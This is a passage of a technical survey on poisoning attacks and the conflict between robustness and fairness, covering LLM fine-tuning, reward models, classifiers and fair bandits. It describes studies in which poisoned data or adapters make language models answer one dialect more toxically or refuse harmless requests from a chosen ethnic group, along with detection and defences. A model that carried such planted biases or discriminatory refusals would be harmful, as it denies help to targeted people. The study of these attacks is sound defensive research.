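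Existing remedies that reduced the bias also limited gains in quality. Under WARM, which averages several reward models, the word spread to every answer. InfoRM and RRM, which try to make the reward model ignore irrelevant features, held the word to at most 59% and 67% of answers respectively, but the trained models' answers beat the original model's only 64% and 70% of the time, compared with more than 90% under WARM. Collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model substantially suppressed the bias only in the fifth round, when quality also improved more slowly. Hahm and colleagues designed a detection test, but its false-positive rate was 56%. They built the link between bias and quality deliberately, and whether it arises in ordinary training is still unknown.

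### Worse answers for speakers of one dialect

In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) poisoned the data for supervised fine-tuning with examples that paired prompts in African American English with stereotyped responses. They then measured how toxic the model's answers were to prompts in that dialect and to equivalent prompts in standard American English. The table gives toxicity scores for Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, where higher scores mean more toxic answers.

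| Poisoned examples (share of data) | 1B, African American English | 1B, standard English | 3B, African American English | 3B, standard English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 40 (1%) | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 200 (5%) | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |
| 50 (0.33%) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 (0.66%) | 4.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 200 (1.31%) | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Answers to African American English were more toxic in every row, including the first, which had no poisoning. Poisoning at 5% widened the larger model's gap from 4.5 to 30.6 points. Other results are erratic. For example, the larger model was less toxic with 40 poisoned examples than with none. Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, but with 200 poisoned examples in the larger dataset, the gap was 58.7 points for the smaller model and only 0.6 for the larger one. Repeated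 training runs would show how much of this is due to chance.

GPT-4o, used as a judge, found racial stereotypes even in answers with low toxicity scores. The published ratings cover only prompts in African American English, so they do not show how often speakers of standard English received similar answers.

### Refusing to help one group

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of group disparity. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and the paper's attack extends these refusals to harmless requests that involve a chosen group. The attacker poisons an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can download and attach to a language model.

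One test used ChatDoctor, a medical chatbot that asks patients for their ethnicity. Al Mamun and colleagues submitted 100 medical questions from patients described as South Asian, then the same 100 from patients of other ethnicities. With 1% of the adapter's training data poisoned, the chatbot refused 23% of the questions from South Asian patients and almost none of the others, a parity gap of 23%. Because the questions were identical, differences in medical need cannot explain the gap. With only 100 questions, the 23% refusal rate has a margin of error of about 8 points.

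In a second test, a language model summarised CVs and judged whether the candidates suited a job. The attack targeted Stanford graduates. At 1% poisoning, the system rejected 27% of suitable candidates from Stanford, but only 2% when the same CVs named another university. Al Mamun and colleagues report a parity gap of about 27%, although the two rates differ by 25 points. In nine other chat applications, on subjects such as business and education, the gap reached 38%.

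In tests of the underlying attack, models remained about as helpful and safe on other topics, so standard quality checks would not reveal the bias. Further training on unrelated material weakened the refusals but did not eliminate them. Existing detectors for poisoned models largely missed the attack.

### Would the refusals carry over to reinforcement learning?

Al Mamun and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to copy refusals directly. An attacker who poisoned comparisons would have to make the reward model give higher scores to refusals for the target group, and the policy would then have to learn from those scores.

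The starting refusal rate matters a great deal. If the model initially refuses only 0.1% of harmless questions from the target group, the formula for the trained policy shows that reaching a 23% refusal rate at $\beta = 1$ requires a score difference of about 5.7, so refusals would have to win 99.7% of the group's comparisons. At $\beta = 3$ they would have to win about 87%. PPO would also have few refusals to reinforce, because it learns from answers the model produces.

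For an attack to work, the learned preference must also affect answers to new prompts, and Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* that it may not. Their supervised attacks, which included teaching models to refuse harmless health questions, succeeded on 82–100% of new test prompts. They also used DPO with 10% of the comparisons poisoned to make models volunteer negative opinions about AI. This attack succeeded on 30% of new prompts with one model and 7% with another, although both models had learned to favour the poisoned answer in about 99% of the training pairs. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differed, but it suggests that success rates from supervised fine-tuning overstate what the same share of poisoned comparisons would achieve.

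An attacker could also poison the supervised stage and leave the later comparisons alone. Annotators would then counteract the attack, because a refusal is usually a worse answer to a harmless question. If they preferred full answers 80% of the time, training at $\beta = 1$ would cut a 23% refusal rate to about 7%. This correction only works if the comparisons include enough prompts from the affected group. If they include none, the reward model has to generalise from other users' prompts.

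Existing evidence suggests that preference training may not remove a bias. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, trained Llama 3 8B with three preference methods and measured which personality traits and jobs it associated with speakers of African American English. The associations barely changed overall, and supervised fine-tuning beforehand made them even harder to change. This finding may not apply to refusals, because annotators can see a refusal and mark it down, while these associations are hidden in the model's word probabilities.

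## Why robustness and fairness can conflict

A robust system keeps performing well when someone interferes with it. Most defences for learning agents aim at robustness, which can work against fairness. Robust training may protect total performance by letting one entity do worse, a fairness rule may give an attacker extra influence, and training on attacked examples may widen performance gaps between classes. Most experiments on these effects used classifiers, so only some of their findings apply to policies.

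### What a worst-case total leaves out

Robust reinforcement learning usually prepares an agent for the worst disturbance it might face. In the formulation given in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agent solves

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; J(\pi, \delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of disturbances the designer allows for and $J$ is the expected return. Researchers judge new methods by the same standard. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), for example, reports the highest worst-case returns on its benchmarks.

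Suppose that under the worst attack, policy A gives three creators returns of (10, 10, 1) and policy B gives them (6, 6, 6). Robust training selects A because its worst-case total is 21, against 18 for B. Max-min fairness selects B because its worst-off creator gets 6 rather than 1. The Gini welfare function with weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 also ranks B higher, by 6 to 5.5.

A guarantee about the total return protects individuals only weakly. If 1,000 creators receive equal returns and no attack can lower the total by more than 5%, an attacker could still take everything from 50 of them. The covert bandit attack showed that excluding creators may not lower the total at all.

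The objective also determines which attacks the agent trains against. Suppose one attack cuts three creators' returns to (7, 7, 7), a total of 21, and another shifts them to (14, 14, 0), a total of 28. A simulated adversary that minimises the total will always use the first, so the agent never trains against the second, which leaves one creator with nothing.

### How a fairness rule can give an attacker leverage

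Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, poisoned classifiers that had to satisfy equalised odds. Under this rule, people with the same true outcome $y$ must face similar error rates whichever group they belong to:

$$\left|\Pr(\text{error} \mid \text{group } 0, y) - \Pr(\text{error} \mid \text{group } 1, y)\right| \le \delta$$

The rule gives a small subgroup as much influence as a large one. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records, of which 500 belong to the smallest subgroup, and a classifier gets 10% of that subgroup wrong. An attacker adds 500 misleading records to the subgroup, and the classifier gets all of them wrong. The added records make up less than 5% of the enlarged dataset, so they need not affect an ordinary classifier much. But the subgroup's measured error rate rises from 10% to 55%. To satisfy the rule, the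 classifier must either fit the misleading records or make far more errors on the other group.

Chang and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Their attacker added real records from a separate pool and, in the weaker version of the attack, could not change any labels. The most effective attack placed most of its records in the smallest subgroup, Black defendants with the less common label. When the added records equalled 20% of the clean data, the accuracy of the fair classifiers fell close to that of always predicting the most common outcome. The classifiers without a fairness rule lost noticeably less accuracy.

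Without a fairness rule, poisoning did more damage to predictions for the minority group than for the white majority. Adding a fairness rule reversed this, because the classifier lowered its accuracy for the majority to match its accuracy for the poisoned subgroup.

The attack also undermined fairness. The table shows the gap in error rates on new data when the added records equalled 10% of the clean data. A smaller $\delta$ means a stricter rule.

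| Training data | No fairness rule | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.01$ | $\delta = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Poisoned, labels unchanged | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

The fairness rule reduced the gap on clean data, but under attack the strictest version of it produced the largest gap. The classifiers had equalised error rates on the poisoned records but not on genuine cases.

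The experiment favoured the attacker in some ways. The attacker knew the clean training data, and Chang and colleagues had moved hard-to-predict records out of the clean and test data and into the attacker's pool. But adding hard records at random had little effect on accuracy, so the damage depended on which records the attacker chose.

A fair bandit can have a similar weakness. In the earlier example with a comparison threshold of 0.06, three creators with estimates from 0.50 to 0.60 shared the showings, and a fourth at 0.40 got none. If an attacker raises the fourth creator's estimate to 0.45, that creator joins the chain and gets a quarter of the showings. A learner that chose the highest estimate would give that creator no showings until the attacker had added more than 0.20. The attack lowers the average reward per showing from 0.55 to about 0.51 without breaking the merit rule, because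 the rule never requires a learner to favour the better option.

Attackers can also exploit the way a system measures fairness. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model by sending updates to a server, which combines them. The FairFed method gives more weight to organisations whose unfairness score is close to the overall average. Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fairis* that a malicious organisation can match this average and keep nearly the maximum weight while making the model more biased.

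The alternative from Trivedi and colleagues makes each participant's weight proportional to $\eta - F_k$, where $F_k$ is the participant's unfairness score from 0 to 1 and $\eta$ is slightly above 1. Suppose $\eta = 1.01$, the attacker scores 0.85 and two honest participants score 0.22 each. The attacker's weight is then $0.16/(0.16 + 0.79 + 0.79)$, or 9%, compared with 33% under equal weighting. The guarantee assumes that attackers report their own unfairness honestly, but a real attacker would have good reason to lie. The method also gave no protection when the honest participants were already unfair. Trivedi and colleagues did not compare it with FairTrade, which had contained a similar attack much better than FairFed in an earlier study.

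Fairness rules may also make it easier to change a decision after training. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025), a review of such conflicts, describes evidence that these rules can move a classifier's decision boundary closer to the training examples. A smaller change to a person's data is then enough to reverse the decision.

### How adversarial training widens gaps between classes

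Adversarial training alters each training example slightly, in the way that most increases the model's error, and trains the model on the altered version. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *To be Robust or to be Fair* that this benefits some classes much more than others. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images divided equally among ten classes, such as cats and cars.

The ordinary model got every attacked image wrong, so there was no gap between cars and cats under attack. Adversarial training made both classes more robust but opened a gap, cutting the error rate under attack to 34.3% for cars and only to 82.7% for cats. On unaltered images, the error rate rose from 1.8% to 6.1% for cars and from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats.

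Xu and colleagues also proved that adversarial training can favour the easier class in a simple model with two bell-shaped classes. Suppose the easy class is centred on −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class on +2 with a standard deviation of 2. The classifier separates them with a dividing line, and the attacker can move any point by up to 1. The table shows the error rates when the classifier minimises each of three quantities.

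| What the classifier minimises | Easy class, no attack | Hard class, no attack | Easy class, attacked | Hard class, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error without an attack | 4.8% | 12.1% | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| Average error under attack | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 35.2% |
| Worst class's error under attack | 4.8% | 12.2% | 25.2% | 25.2% |

Minimising average error under attack moves the line between the classes toward the hard class. This lowers that average from 25.3% to 23.0%, but raises the hard class's error both with and without an attack. Minimising the worst class's error undoes the shift but raises average error under attack by about two percentage points.

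Later studies found the same pattern in image classifiers. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* reports that training against larger alterations produced larger gaps in accuracy under attack. In *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured 71.9% accuracy under attack for ships and 21.2% for cats. They argue that cats are harder to classify because they resemble dogs, deer and birds, and that standard adversarial training does not account for this because it averages over all examples. Their method, which gives more weight to the classes with the highest risk, narrowed the gaps.

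*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) examined 22 publicly available robust models, 17 of them trained on CIFAR-10. Cats were the least robust class in 76% of the CIFAR-10 models, and models that were more robust overall tended to have a larger gap between their most and least robust classes. Part of that correlation may be arithmetic, since a model whose robustness scores are all near zero cannot have a large gap.

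The classes in these studies are kinds of object, such as cats and cars. A gap in accuracy between them shows that robust training can work poorly on difficult cases, but it is not evidence that a particular group of people will fare worse. That depends on whether the group's cases are harder for the model.

### When robustness protects fairness

Robustness and fairness appear more compatible in studies of group fairness. *To Be Robust and to Be Fair* (Chai and Wang, 2023) compares attacks on accuracy with attacks on parity. An attack on accuracy lowers the scores of people who should get a favourable decision and raises the scores of those who should not. An attack on parity lowers every score in the disadvantaged group and raises every score in the advantaged one. Both attacks therefore lower the score of a disadvantaged applicant who deserves a loan, and a defence against one also protects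 that applicant against the other.

The two attacks push in opposite directions for an advantaged applicant who deserves a loan. Chai and Wang prove that defending against one attack can still give some protection against the other, because a smooth model treats similar people similarly. Their guarantee is weaker when the closest matches between the two groups are less alike.

In one test, small alterations to photographs raised a gender classifier's gap in true positive rates between younger and older people from 0.03 to 0.86. Across four datasets, fairness training alone did not prevent such increases, but adversarial training for accuracy helped, and combining the two helped most. *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy* (Chai, Jang and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, reached the same conclusion.

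Rivas and Frank (2026) showed in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* that protecting parity from an attack does not correct an existing gap. They trained classifiers to predict which adults earn more than \$50,000 a year and attacked them by altering numerical details such as age and working hours. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a limit on the parity gap between men and women.

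In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on low earners. The opportunity gap is the share of high-earning men that the model correctly identifies minus the same share for high-earning women, in percentage points. A negative gap means the model identifies a larger share of the women.

| Model and training | Balanced accuracy, attacked | Parity gap, no attack | Parity gap, attacked | Opportunity gap, attacked |
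|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 64.1% | 19.0 | 23.9 | 14.0 |
| Logistic regression, adversarial | 71.9% | 18.5 | 19.2 | 16.1 |
| Logistic regression, adversarial with limit | 67.3% | 9.1 | 9.2 | −2.7 |
| Neural network, ordinary | 62.8% | 18.6 | 24.2 | 6.4 |
| Neural network, adversarial | 74.2% | 18.3 | 18.9 | 9.9 |
| Neural network, adversarial with limit | 71.1% | 10.0 | 9.6 | −9.8 |

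Adversarial training prevented 86–90% of the increase in the parity gap that the attack caused in ordinary models, but left the original gap almost unchanged. Adding the limit roughly halved the gap but lowered balanced accuracy by 3–5 percentage points. The gap narrowed mostly because the models classified fewer men as high earners. In logistic regression without an attack, the share of men classified this way fell by 8.4 points, while the share of women rose by only 1.0.

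The strictest limit almost eliminated the parity gap for logistic regression under attack, but the opportunity gap reached 19.9 points in women's favour. Balanced accuracy fell to 59.0%, lower than with ordinary training. Improving one measure of fairness can therefore worsen another, even when the model is robust.

These results come from one dataset and three runs per setting, and the attack targeted accuracy, not fairness. Rivas and Frank did not test a parity limit without adversarial training, so the results do not show whether robustness makes parity harder to achieve. They also cite a 2021 study by Sooksatra and Rivas in which adversarial training worsened a different measure of unfairness on the same dataset.

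### What changes when a policy chooses its own data

Policies, like classifiers, face a conflict between average performance and performance for the worst-off. Small groups also have disproportionate influence in both settings, because any rule that compares groups must estimate the small groups' rates from little data. However, the percentages from classifier experiments do not carry over to policies, because a policy's decisions change the people and situations it encounters later.

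A group that a policy mistreats may leave, which reduces its share of the training objective, whereas a class in a fixed dataset keeps its share however badly the model treats it. In the lending example, the lender's loss from refusing group B roughly halved once half the group stopped applying. An agent trained on average reward would then gain only about half as much from correcting its mistake.

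A policy may also stop collecting the evidence needed to correct it. Chang and colleagues discuss work by Kallus and Zhou on lenders, who observe repayment only from people who received loans. A classifier that treats groups equally in those records can still treat them unfairly across all applicants. A researcher could fix the classifier by collecting the missing outcomes, but a lending policy that keeps refusing a group will keep leaving that group's repayment outcomes out of its own data.

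Caution can worsen unfairness to people an agent knows little about. Suppose a platform estimates that creators A and B are both worth 0.60 per showing, with a margin of error of 0.01 for A and 0.10 for B, who is new. An agent that plans for the worst case values A at 0.59 and B at 0.50, so it always shows A and learns nothing more about B. An optimistic agent values them at 0.61 and 0.70, so it shows B and soon gets a better estimate. The merit rule forbids both preferences, because the evidence does not show that either creator is better. Jabbari and colleagues note that efficient learning algorithms often rely on such optimism, which makes them hard to adapt to a fairness rule.

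### What exact fairness costs without an attacker

The merit rule slows learning even in bandits, and in a Markov decision process the delay can be exponential. Jabbari and colleagues prove this with a row of $n$ states. Moving right takes the agent to the next state, and moving left sends it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which may give 0.5 or 1.

Until the agent reaches the last state, it cannot determine whether moving right is better than moving left, so exact fairness requires it to choose each with equal probability. To reach the end, it must move right $n-1$ times in a row, which takes $2^n - 2$ steps on average. With 20 states, that is about a million steps, whereas an agent without the fairness requirement could get there in 19. With $k$ actions per state, the time needed grows at least in proportion to $k^n$.

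Approximate-choice fairness, which tolerates a small difference $\alpha$ between the two probabilities, helps only a little. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent can move right 55% of the time, but it still needs about 190,000 steps on average to cross 20 states.

Approximate-action fairness ignores Q-value differences of up to $\alpha$, which keeps learning time from growing exponentially with the number of states. Because of discounting, the agent can choose freely at the start without first exploring a very long row of states.

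Jabbari and colleagues use this definition in an algorithm called Fair-E³. In unfamiliar states, the algorithm acts at random until it has reliable estimates of the Q-values. In familiar states, it takes only actions whose estimated value is close to the best, either to earn reward or to reach unfamiliar states.

Its learning time is polynomial in the number of states but includes the factor $k^{1/(1-\gamma)}$. With two actions ($k = 2$), this factor is 1,024 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and about $10^{30}$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. Jabbari and colleagues prove that an exponential dependence on $1/(1-\gamma)$ is unavoidable under this definition, so even the weaker rule may be impractical for an agent that must plan far ahead.

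### Theorem, tendency or choice of objective

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of objective. A policy that gave the three creators (8, 8, 8) under attack would have a higher total, and a higher return for the worst-off creator, than either A or B. When no such policy is available, the designer has to decide how much total return to give up to help the worst-off creator. A designer who maximises the worst-case total gives up none.

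Xu and colleagues' proof that class gaps widen applies only to a simple model with a classifier that minimises average error. In the numerical example, minimising the worst class's error instead removed the effect. Experiments tend to show the same effect in image classifiers, though methods that give more weight to difficult classes can reduce it.

Experiments also show that fairness rules tend to give attackers leverage. Chang and colleagues suspect a fundamental trade-off but do not prove one. Their results suggest that the danger grows as the rule becomes stricter, and the arithmetic of small subgroups suggests that it also grows as the smallest subgroup shrinks.

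Jabbari and colleagues proved a lower bound on learning time for every algorithm that follows the exact merit rule. The proof involves no attacker, so the result does not imply that fair policies must be easier to attack.

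## Requiring more evidence before favouring anyone

Zhang and Wang defend their fair learners by raising the comparison threshold to allow for tampering. The learner then favours one arm over another only if the gap between the arms' estimates is larger than noise and tampering together could produce.

The idea comes from work on regret. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced the corruption budget $C$ to model problems such as click fraud, where a bot repeatedly triggers a rival's advertisement without clicking on it. Changes that total $C$ cannot move an average of $n$ rewards by more than $C/n$. A learner that widens each arm's confidence interval by $C/n$ will therefore keep the best arm with high probability.

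### The two creators again

In the earlier example, creators A and B were equally good, but the platform dropped B after an adversary removed 15 units from its first 100 rewards. The threshold was $1/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose the platform had instead used

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{15}{n}$$

At $n = 100$ this threshold is 0.25, well above the gap of 0.15 that the attack created, so the platform keeps B. Tampering that totals 15 units can never create a gap larger than $15/n$, so the platform never drops B, no matter when the adversary makes its changes.

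The new rule takes longer to drop a worse creator. If A were worth 0.6 and B only 0.4, the old rule would drop B at the first check, after 100 showings of each creator. The new rule needs about 133 showings of each, and the 33 extra showings of B lose the platform 6.6 units of reward. An adversary who uses its 15 units to raise B's rewards can delay the drop until each creator has had 225 showings. Until then, A gets only half the showings despite being the better creator, which the merit rule permits.

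A smaller gap takes longer to detect, but each showing of B, the weaker creator, loses less. With a true gap of 0.05, the platform needs 900 showings of each creator instead of 400, and the extra 500 showings of B lose 25 units. With a gap of 0.01, it needs about 12,800 instead of 10,000, and the extra showings of B lose about 28 units. When there is no attack, the platform loses at most 30 units by using the allowance, whatever the gap. That is twice the attack budget the allowance protects against.

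### Two changes to the linear learner

An adversary can corrupt both the linear learner's initial screening and its later comparisons, so Zhang and Wang change both steps. The period of random choice at the start now lasts

$$C_a \log T + \gamma C$$

rounds, where the second term is new, and the comparison threshold in round $t$ becomes

$$\epsilon_t = C_b\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t}} + \kappa\,\frac{C}{t}$$

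where $C_a$, $C_b$, $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ are constants that depend on the problem.

The longer random period protects the screening step. The learner screens out a creator only if a gap of more than $h/2$ separates it from the leading chain, where $h$ is the margin by which every creator must be the best for some viewers. This is safe if every initial estimate is within $h/4$ of the truth, and the proof allows $h/8$ for noise and $h/8$ for tampering. If the estimates were simple averages, with $h = 0.2$ and a tampering budget of $C = 15$, tampering could move each one by at most 0.025 once the platform had shown each creator 600 times. The attack that subtracts a large constant from each of the victim's rewards would run out of budget long before then.

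The higher threshold protects the later comparisons. Its denominator is $t$, the total number of rounds, whereas the allowance in the two-creator example used the number of times each creator had been shown. Dividing by $t$ is safe only if every creator keeps collecting data at a steady rate. This holds in the linear model because each creator is assumed to be the clear best for some fixed share of the audience, so the learner has to keep showing it to those viewers.

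### Three changes to the smooth learner

The smooth learner estimates rewards locally, so an adversary can use its whole budget on one kind of viewer, where there are few genuine rewards to dilute the false ones. Zhang and Wang counter this with longer epochs, wider neighbourhoods and higher thresholds.

The first epoch, in which the learner shows every creator equally, grows roughly in proportion to $C$. The width of the neighbourhoods involves a compromise. If a creator has $N$ showings in an epoch and viewers have $d$ characteristics, a neighbourhood of radius $H$ contains about $NH^d$ of those showings, so tampering can shift the estimate by about $C/(NH^d)$. A larger $H$ reduces this error but mixes in less similar viewers, which adds an error of about $H^\beta$, where $\beta$ measures the smoothness of the rewards. The two errors balance at

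$$H = \left(\frac{C}{N}\right)^{1/(\beta+d)}$$

and the learner uses this radius whenever it exceeds the one it would use without an adversary. Finally, the threshold rises by a term proportional to $(C/n_q)^{\beta/(\beta+d)}$, where $n_q$ is the length of the epoch.

If $\beta = d = 2$, with a million showings and a budget of 10,000, the radius rises from 0.1 to about 0.32 and the error from tampering is about 0.1, ignoring constants. The error would be about 0.01 in the linear model, where every observation helps to estimate the whole reward function, so with local estimation the same budget causes ten times the error here.

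### What the guarantees cost

For linear rewards, if the adversary stays within its budget, the robust learner satisfies the merit rule for every kind of viewer in every round with probability at least $1 - 1/T$. The smooth learner's guarantee is the same up to logarithmic factors. The table gives the order of the regret for linear rewards.

| Learner | Tampering | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | None | $\log T$ |
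| Fair | None | $\log^2 T$ |
| Robust and fair | Up to $C$ | $\log^2 T + C$ |

Over a million rounds, $\log T$ is about 14 and $\log^2 T$ is about 191, so, ignoring constants, a budget of 1,000 would account for most of the last row.

Zhang and Wang prove matching lower bounds, so no learner with the same fairness guarantee can improve on these orders across all problems of this kind. The extra factor of $\log T$ comes from viewers for whom two creators are nearly tied. A fair learner must be right with probability $1 - 1/T$, so it cannot rank creators whose rewards differ by less than about $\sqrt{\log T/t}$ and must show them equally. The share of viewers affected is also about $\sqrt{\log T/t}$, so the expected loss in round $t$ is about the product of the two, $\log T/t$, which adds up to $\log^2 T$. A learner without the rule can act on its best guess, which is usually wrong only for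 gaps of about $1/\sqrt{t}$, so it loses about $1/t$ in round $t$, or $\log T$ in total.

The loss due to $C$ has nothing to do with fairness, as a short argument from Lykouris and colleagues shows. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the adversary changes one reward by 1 in each of the first $C$ rounds to make the arms look identical. A learner can only guess during those rounds, so it loses $C/2$ on average.

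For smooth rewards, the cost of tampering also depends on how common near-ties are. Suppose the share of viewers for whom two creators differ by less than $\delta$ is at most of order $\delta^\alpha$. If $\alpha\beta \ge d$, tampering adds regret of order $C$. Otherwise it adds, up to logarithmic factors,

$$C^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+d)}\; T^{(d-\alpha\beta)/(\beta+d)}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 2$ and four viewer characteristics, a budget of 1,000 over a million rounds adds about 10,000, ten times the budget. This term also has a matching lower bound, so a better algorithm could not remove it.

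### How the defence performed in simulations

Zhang and Wang tested the linear learner on ten arms and viewers with ten characteristics, over 10,000 rounds. The adversary had a budget of 200 and could attack five of the arms, replacing their expected rewards with −4 until the budget ran out. Since the arms' rewards average close to zero, the budget allows roughly 50 false rewards. A second test kept the same budget and number of rounds but used four arms with smooth, bell-shaped rewards, two of them under attack.

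A third used a real dataset of 6,497 wines, each with 11 chemical measurements and a quality score. The learner assigned each wine to an economy, mid-range or premium agent. Zhang and Wang invented the agents' profits, which depend on quality. The adversary set the observed profits of the economy and premium agents to zero while its budget lasted.

Each cell in the table gives the regret, then the number of unfair rounds, both averaged over ten runs under attack. A round is unfair if the learner broke the merit rule for the viewer or wine that arrived. "Ordinary" means UCB in the linear tests and a simplified version of the algorithm by Hu, Kallus and Mao in the smooth tests.

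| Test | Robust and fair | Fair | Ordinary | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10 arms | 2,771 / 446 | 7,069 / 4,752 | 3,525 / 3,902 | 22,860 / 0 |
| Smooth, 4 arms | 1,383 / 148 | 1,933 / 3,043 | 1,635 / 2,995 | 4,162 / 0 |
| Wine, linear | 1,775 / 251 | 2,737 / 3,409 | 2,770 / 3,640 | 2,147 / 0 |
| Wine, smooth | 1,620 / 239 | 2,606 / 2,895 | 1,979 / 2,156 | 2,151 / 0 |

The defence cut unfair rounds by more than 90% compared with the undefended fair learner in all four tests, and it had the lowest regret in each. Random choice is never unfair under the merit rule, so a low count of unfair rounds means little unless regret is low too. In the second test, the robust learner had a twentieth as many unfair rounds as the ordinary learner, but its regret was only 15% lower.

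Under attack in the ten-arm test, the undefended fair learner lost twice as much reward as UCB. Without an attack, it had only 12 unfair rounds in 5,000, compared with 352 for UCB. It probably lost more reward under attack because it never revises its initial estimate, whereas UCB keeps retrying neglected arms.

These tests do not confirm the theorem, because Zhang and Wang replaced its constants with much smaller ones. They set $\gamma$ to 4 in the ten-arm test, but the formula in the proof gives at least 500,000 for that problem. With that value, a budget of 200 would require over 100 million rounds of random choice, and the test lasted only 10,000 rounds. With the smaller constants, the learner treated someone unfairly in 446 rounds. Under the theorem, the probability of even one such round would be at most 1 in 10,000.

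In the ten-arm test, the defence also adds regret by lengthening the random period. With $\gamma = 4$, this period lasts about 985 rounds instead of 185. Random choice loses about 2.3 units per round, so the period accounts for roughly 2,250 of the robust learner's regret of 2,771. The platform would incur this loss whether or not anyone attacked. Zhang and Wang did not run the robust learners without an attack, which would have measured how much regret the defence adds in total. They also did not include a learner that resists tampering but has no fairness rule, so we cannot tell from the tests how much each part of the design contributes.

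In the wine study, the profits of the economy and premium agents always add up to 2, and the mid-range agent earns the product of those two profits, which is at most 1, so it is never better than both of the others. This violates the linear theorem's condition that every arm be the clear best somewhere, although the defence still helped. The undefended linear learners did worse than random choice because the attack steered them toward the mid-range agent.

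Second, the count of unfair rounds ignores profit gaps below 0.01, on the grounds that such small differences may be measurement error. For a wine that scores exactly 6, all three agents earn the same, so the count leaves out any favouritism between them. The wine study therefore does not measure the kind of harm that the covert attack causes.

### If the budget is guessed wrong

The learner has to know $C$, or an upper limit on it, in advance. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. In the two-creator example, an allowance of 15 raises the amount an adversary must remove by the first check from just over 10 units to just over 25, so an adversary who can remove 26 still gets B dropped for good. If the guess is too high, the learner stays fair but learns more slowly. With an allowance of 50, the platform needs about 343 showings of each creator to recognise a gap of 0.2, compared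 with 133 for an allowance of 15. A guess close to $T$ would make the linear learner choose at random for the whole run, which is fair but useless to the platform.

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows how regret depends on the learner's guess $\bar C$ of the total corruption. The learner gives less weight to rewards from unfamiliar choices, where a single false reward would distort the estimate most. If $\bar C$ is at least as large as the true total, regret is of order $d\sqrt{T} + d\bar C$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features. If $\bar C$ is too low, the only guarantee is that regret grows no faster than $T$, which is true of any learner with bounded rewards.

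They also prove that no algorithm can avoid this dilemma. If a learner's regret without an attack is at most $R$, then tampering of order $R/d$ can cause regret proportional to $T$ in some problems. A learner with low regret rarely tries arms that look bad, so an adversary can falsify the result of every such try with little total tampering.

Lykouris and colleagues designed a learner that works without being given $C$, but its regret is higher. It runs about $\log T$ copies of the same elimination algorithm and picks one at random each round, with each copy half as likely to be picked as the one before. The rarely used copies learn slowly but are exposed to little of the tampering, because the adversary must set its changes before the learner draws an arm. When a slow copy drops an arm, all the faster copies drop it too.

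This approach corrects mistakes that increase regret, but not those that are only unfair. Suppose an adversary tricks the fastest copy, which makes about half of all choices, into dropping B even though B is as good as A. The slow copies find no difference between the two and drop neither, so nothing restores B in the fastest copy. B ends up with about a quarter of the showings and A with three quarters, without any increase in regret.

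Zhang and Wang suggest replacing $C$ with an upper estimate that changes over time, but they leave the proof to future work. Rewards alone may not be enough to make this estimate. If B's rewards average 0.45, B could equally well be a creator worth 0.6 whose rewards someone has lowered or a creator who is really worth 0.45. A platform would need outside evidence, such as the number of fake accounts it has caught and its estimate of how many it has missed.

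### Where the guarantees stop

The theorems assume that viewers arrive independently from a fixed population, but a real audience changes, and the linear learner's threshold keeps shrinking with $t$ even when it does. If sports fans stay away for a month, the learner may collect little new data about a sports creator, yet it requires less and less evidence before ranking that creator. Fake viewers cause a similar problem, because an attacker who sends them chooses both who arrives and what reward the platform records.

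Large platforms also need far more random showings than small ones. With $K$ creators, at least one is the clear best for no more than $1/K$ of the audience. The constant $\gamma$ is proportional to $K^2$ divided by the smallest such share, so it grows at least as fast as $K^3$. Doubling the number of creators therefore multiplies the random showings needed per unit of $C$ by at least eight. Zhang and Wang tested at most ten arms.

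In these results, merit means expected reward, whatever that reward reflects. If viewers watch one group's clips for less time out of prejudice, the robust learner will treat that group's creators as less deserving, with high confidence. The allowance for tampering does not help, because nobody has tampered with anything.

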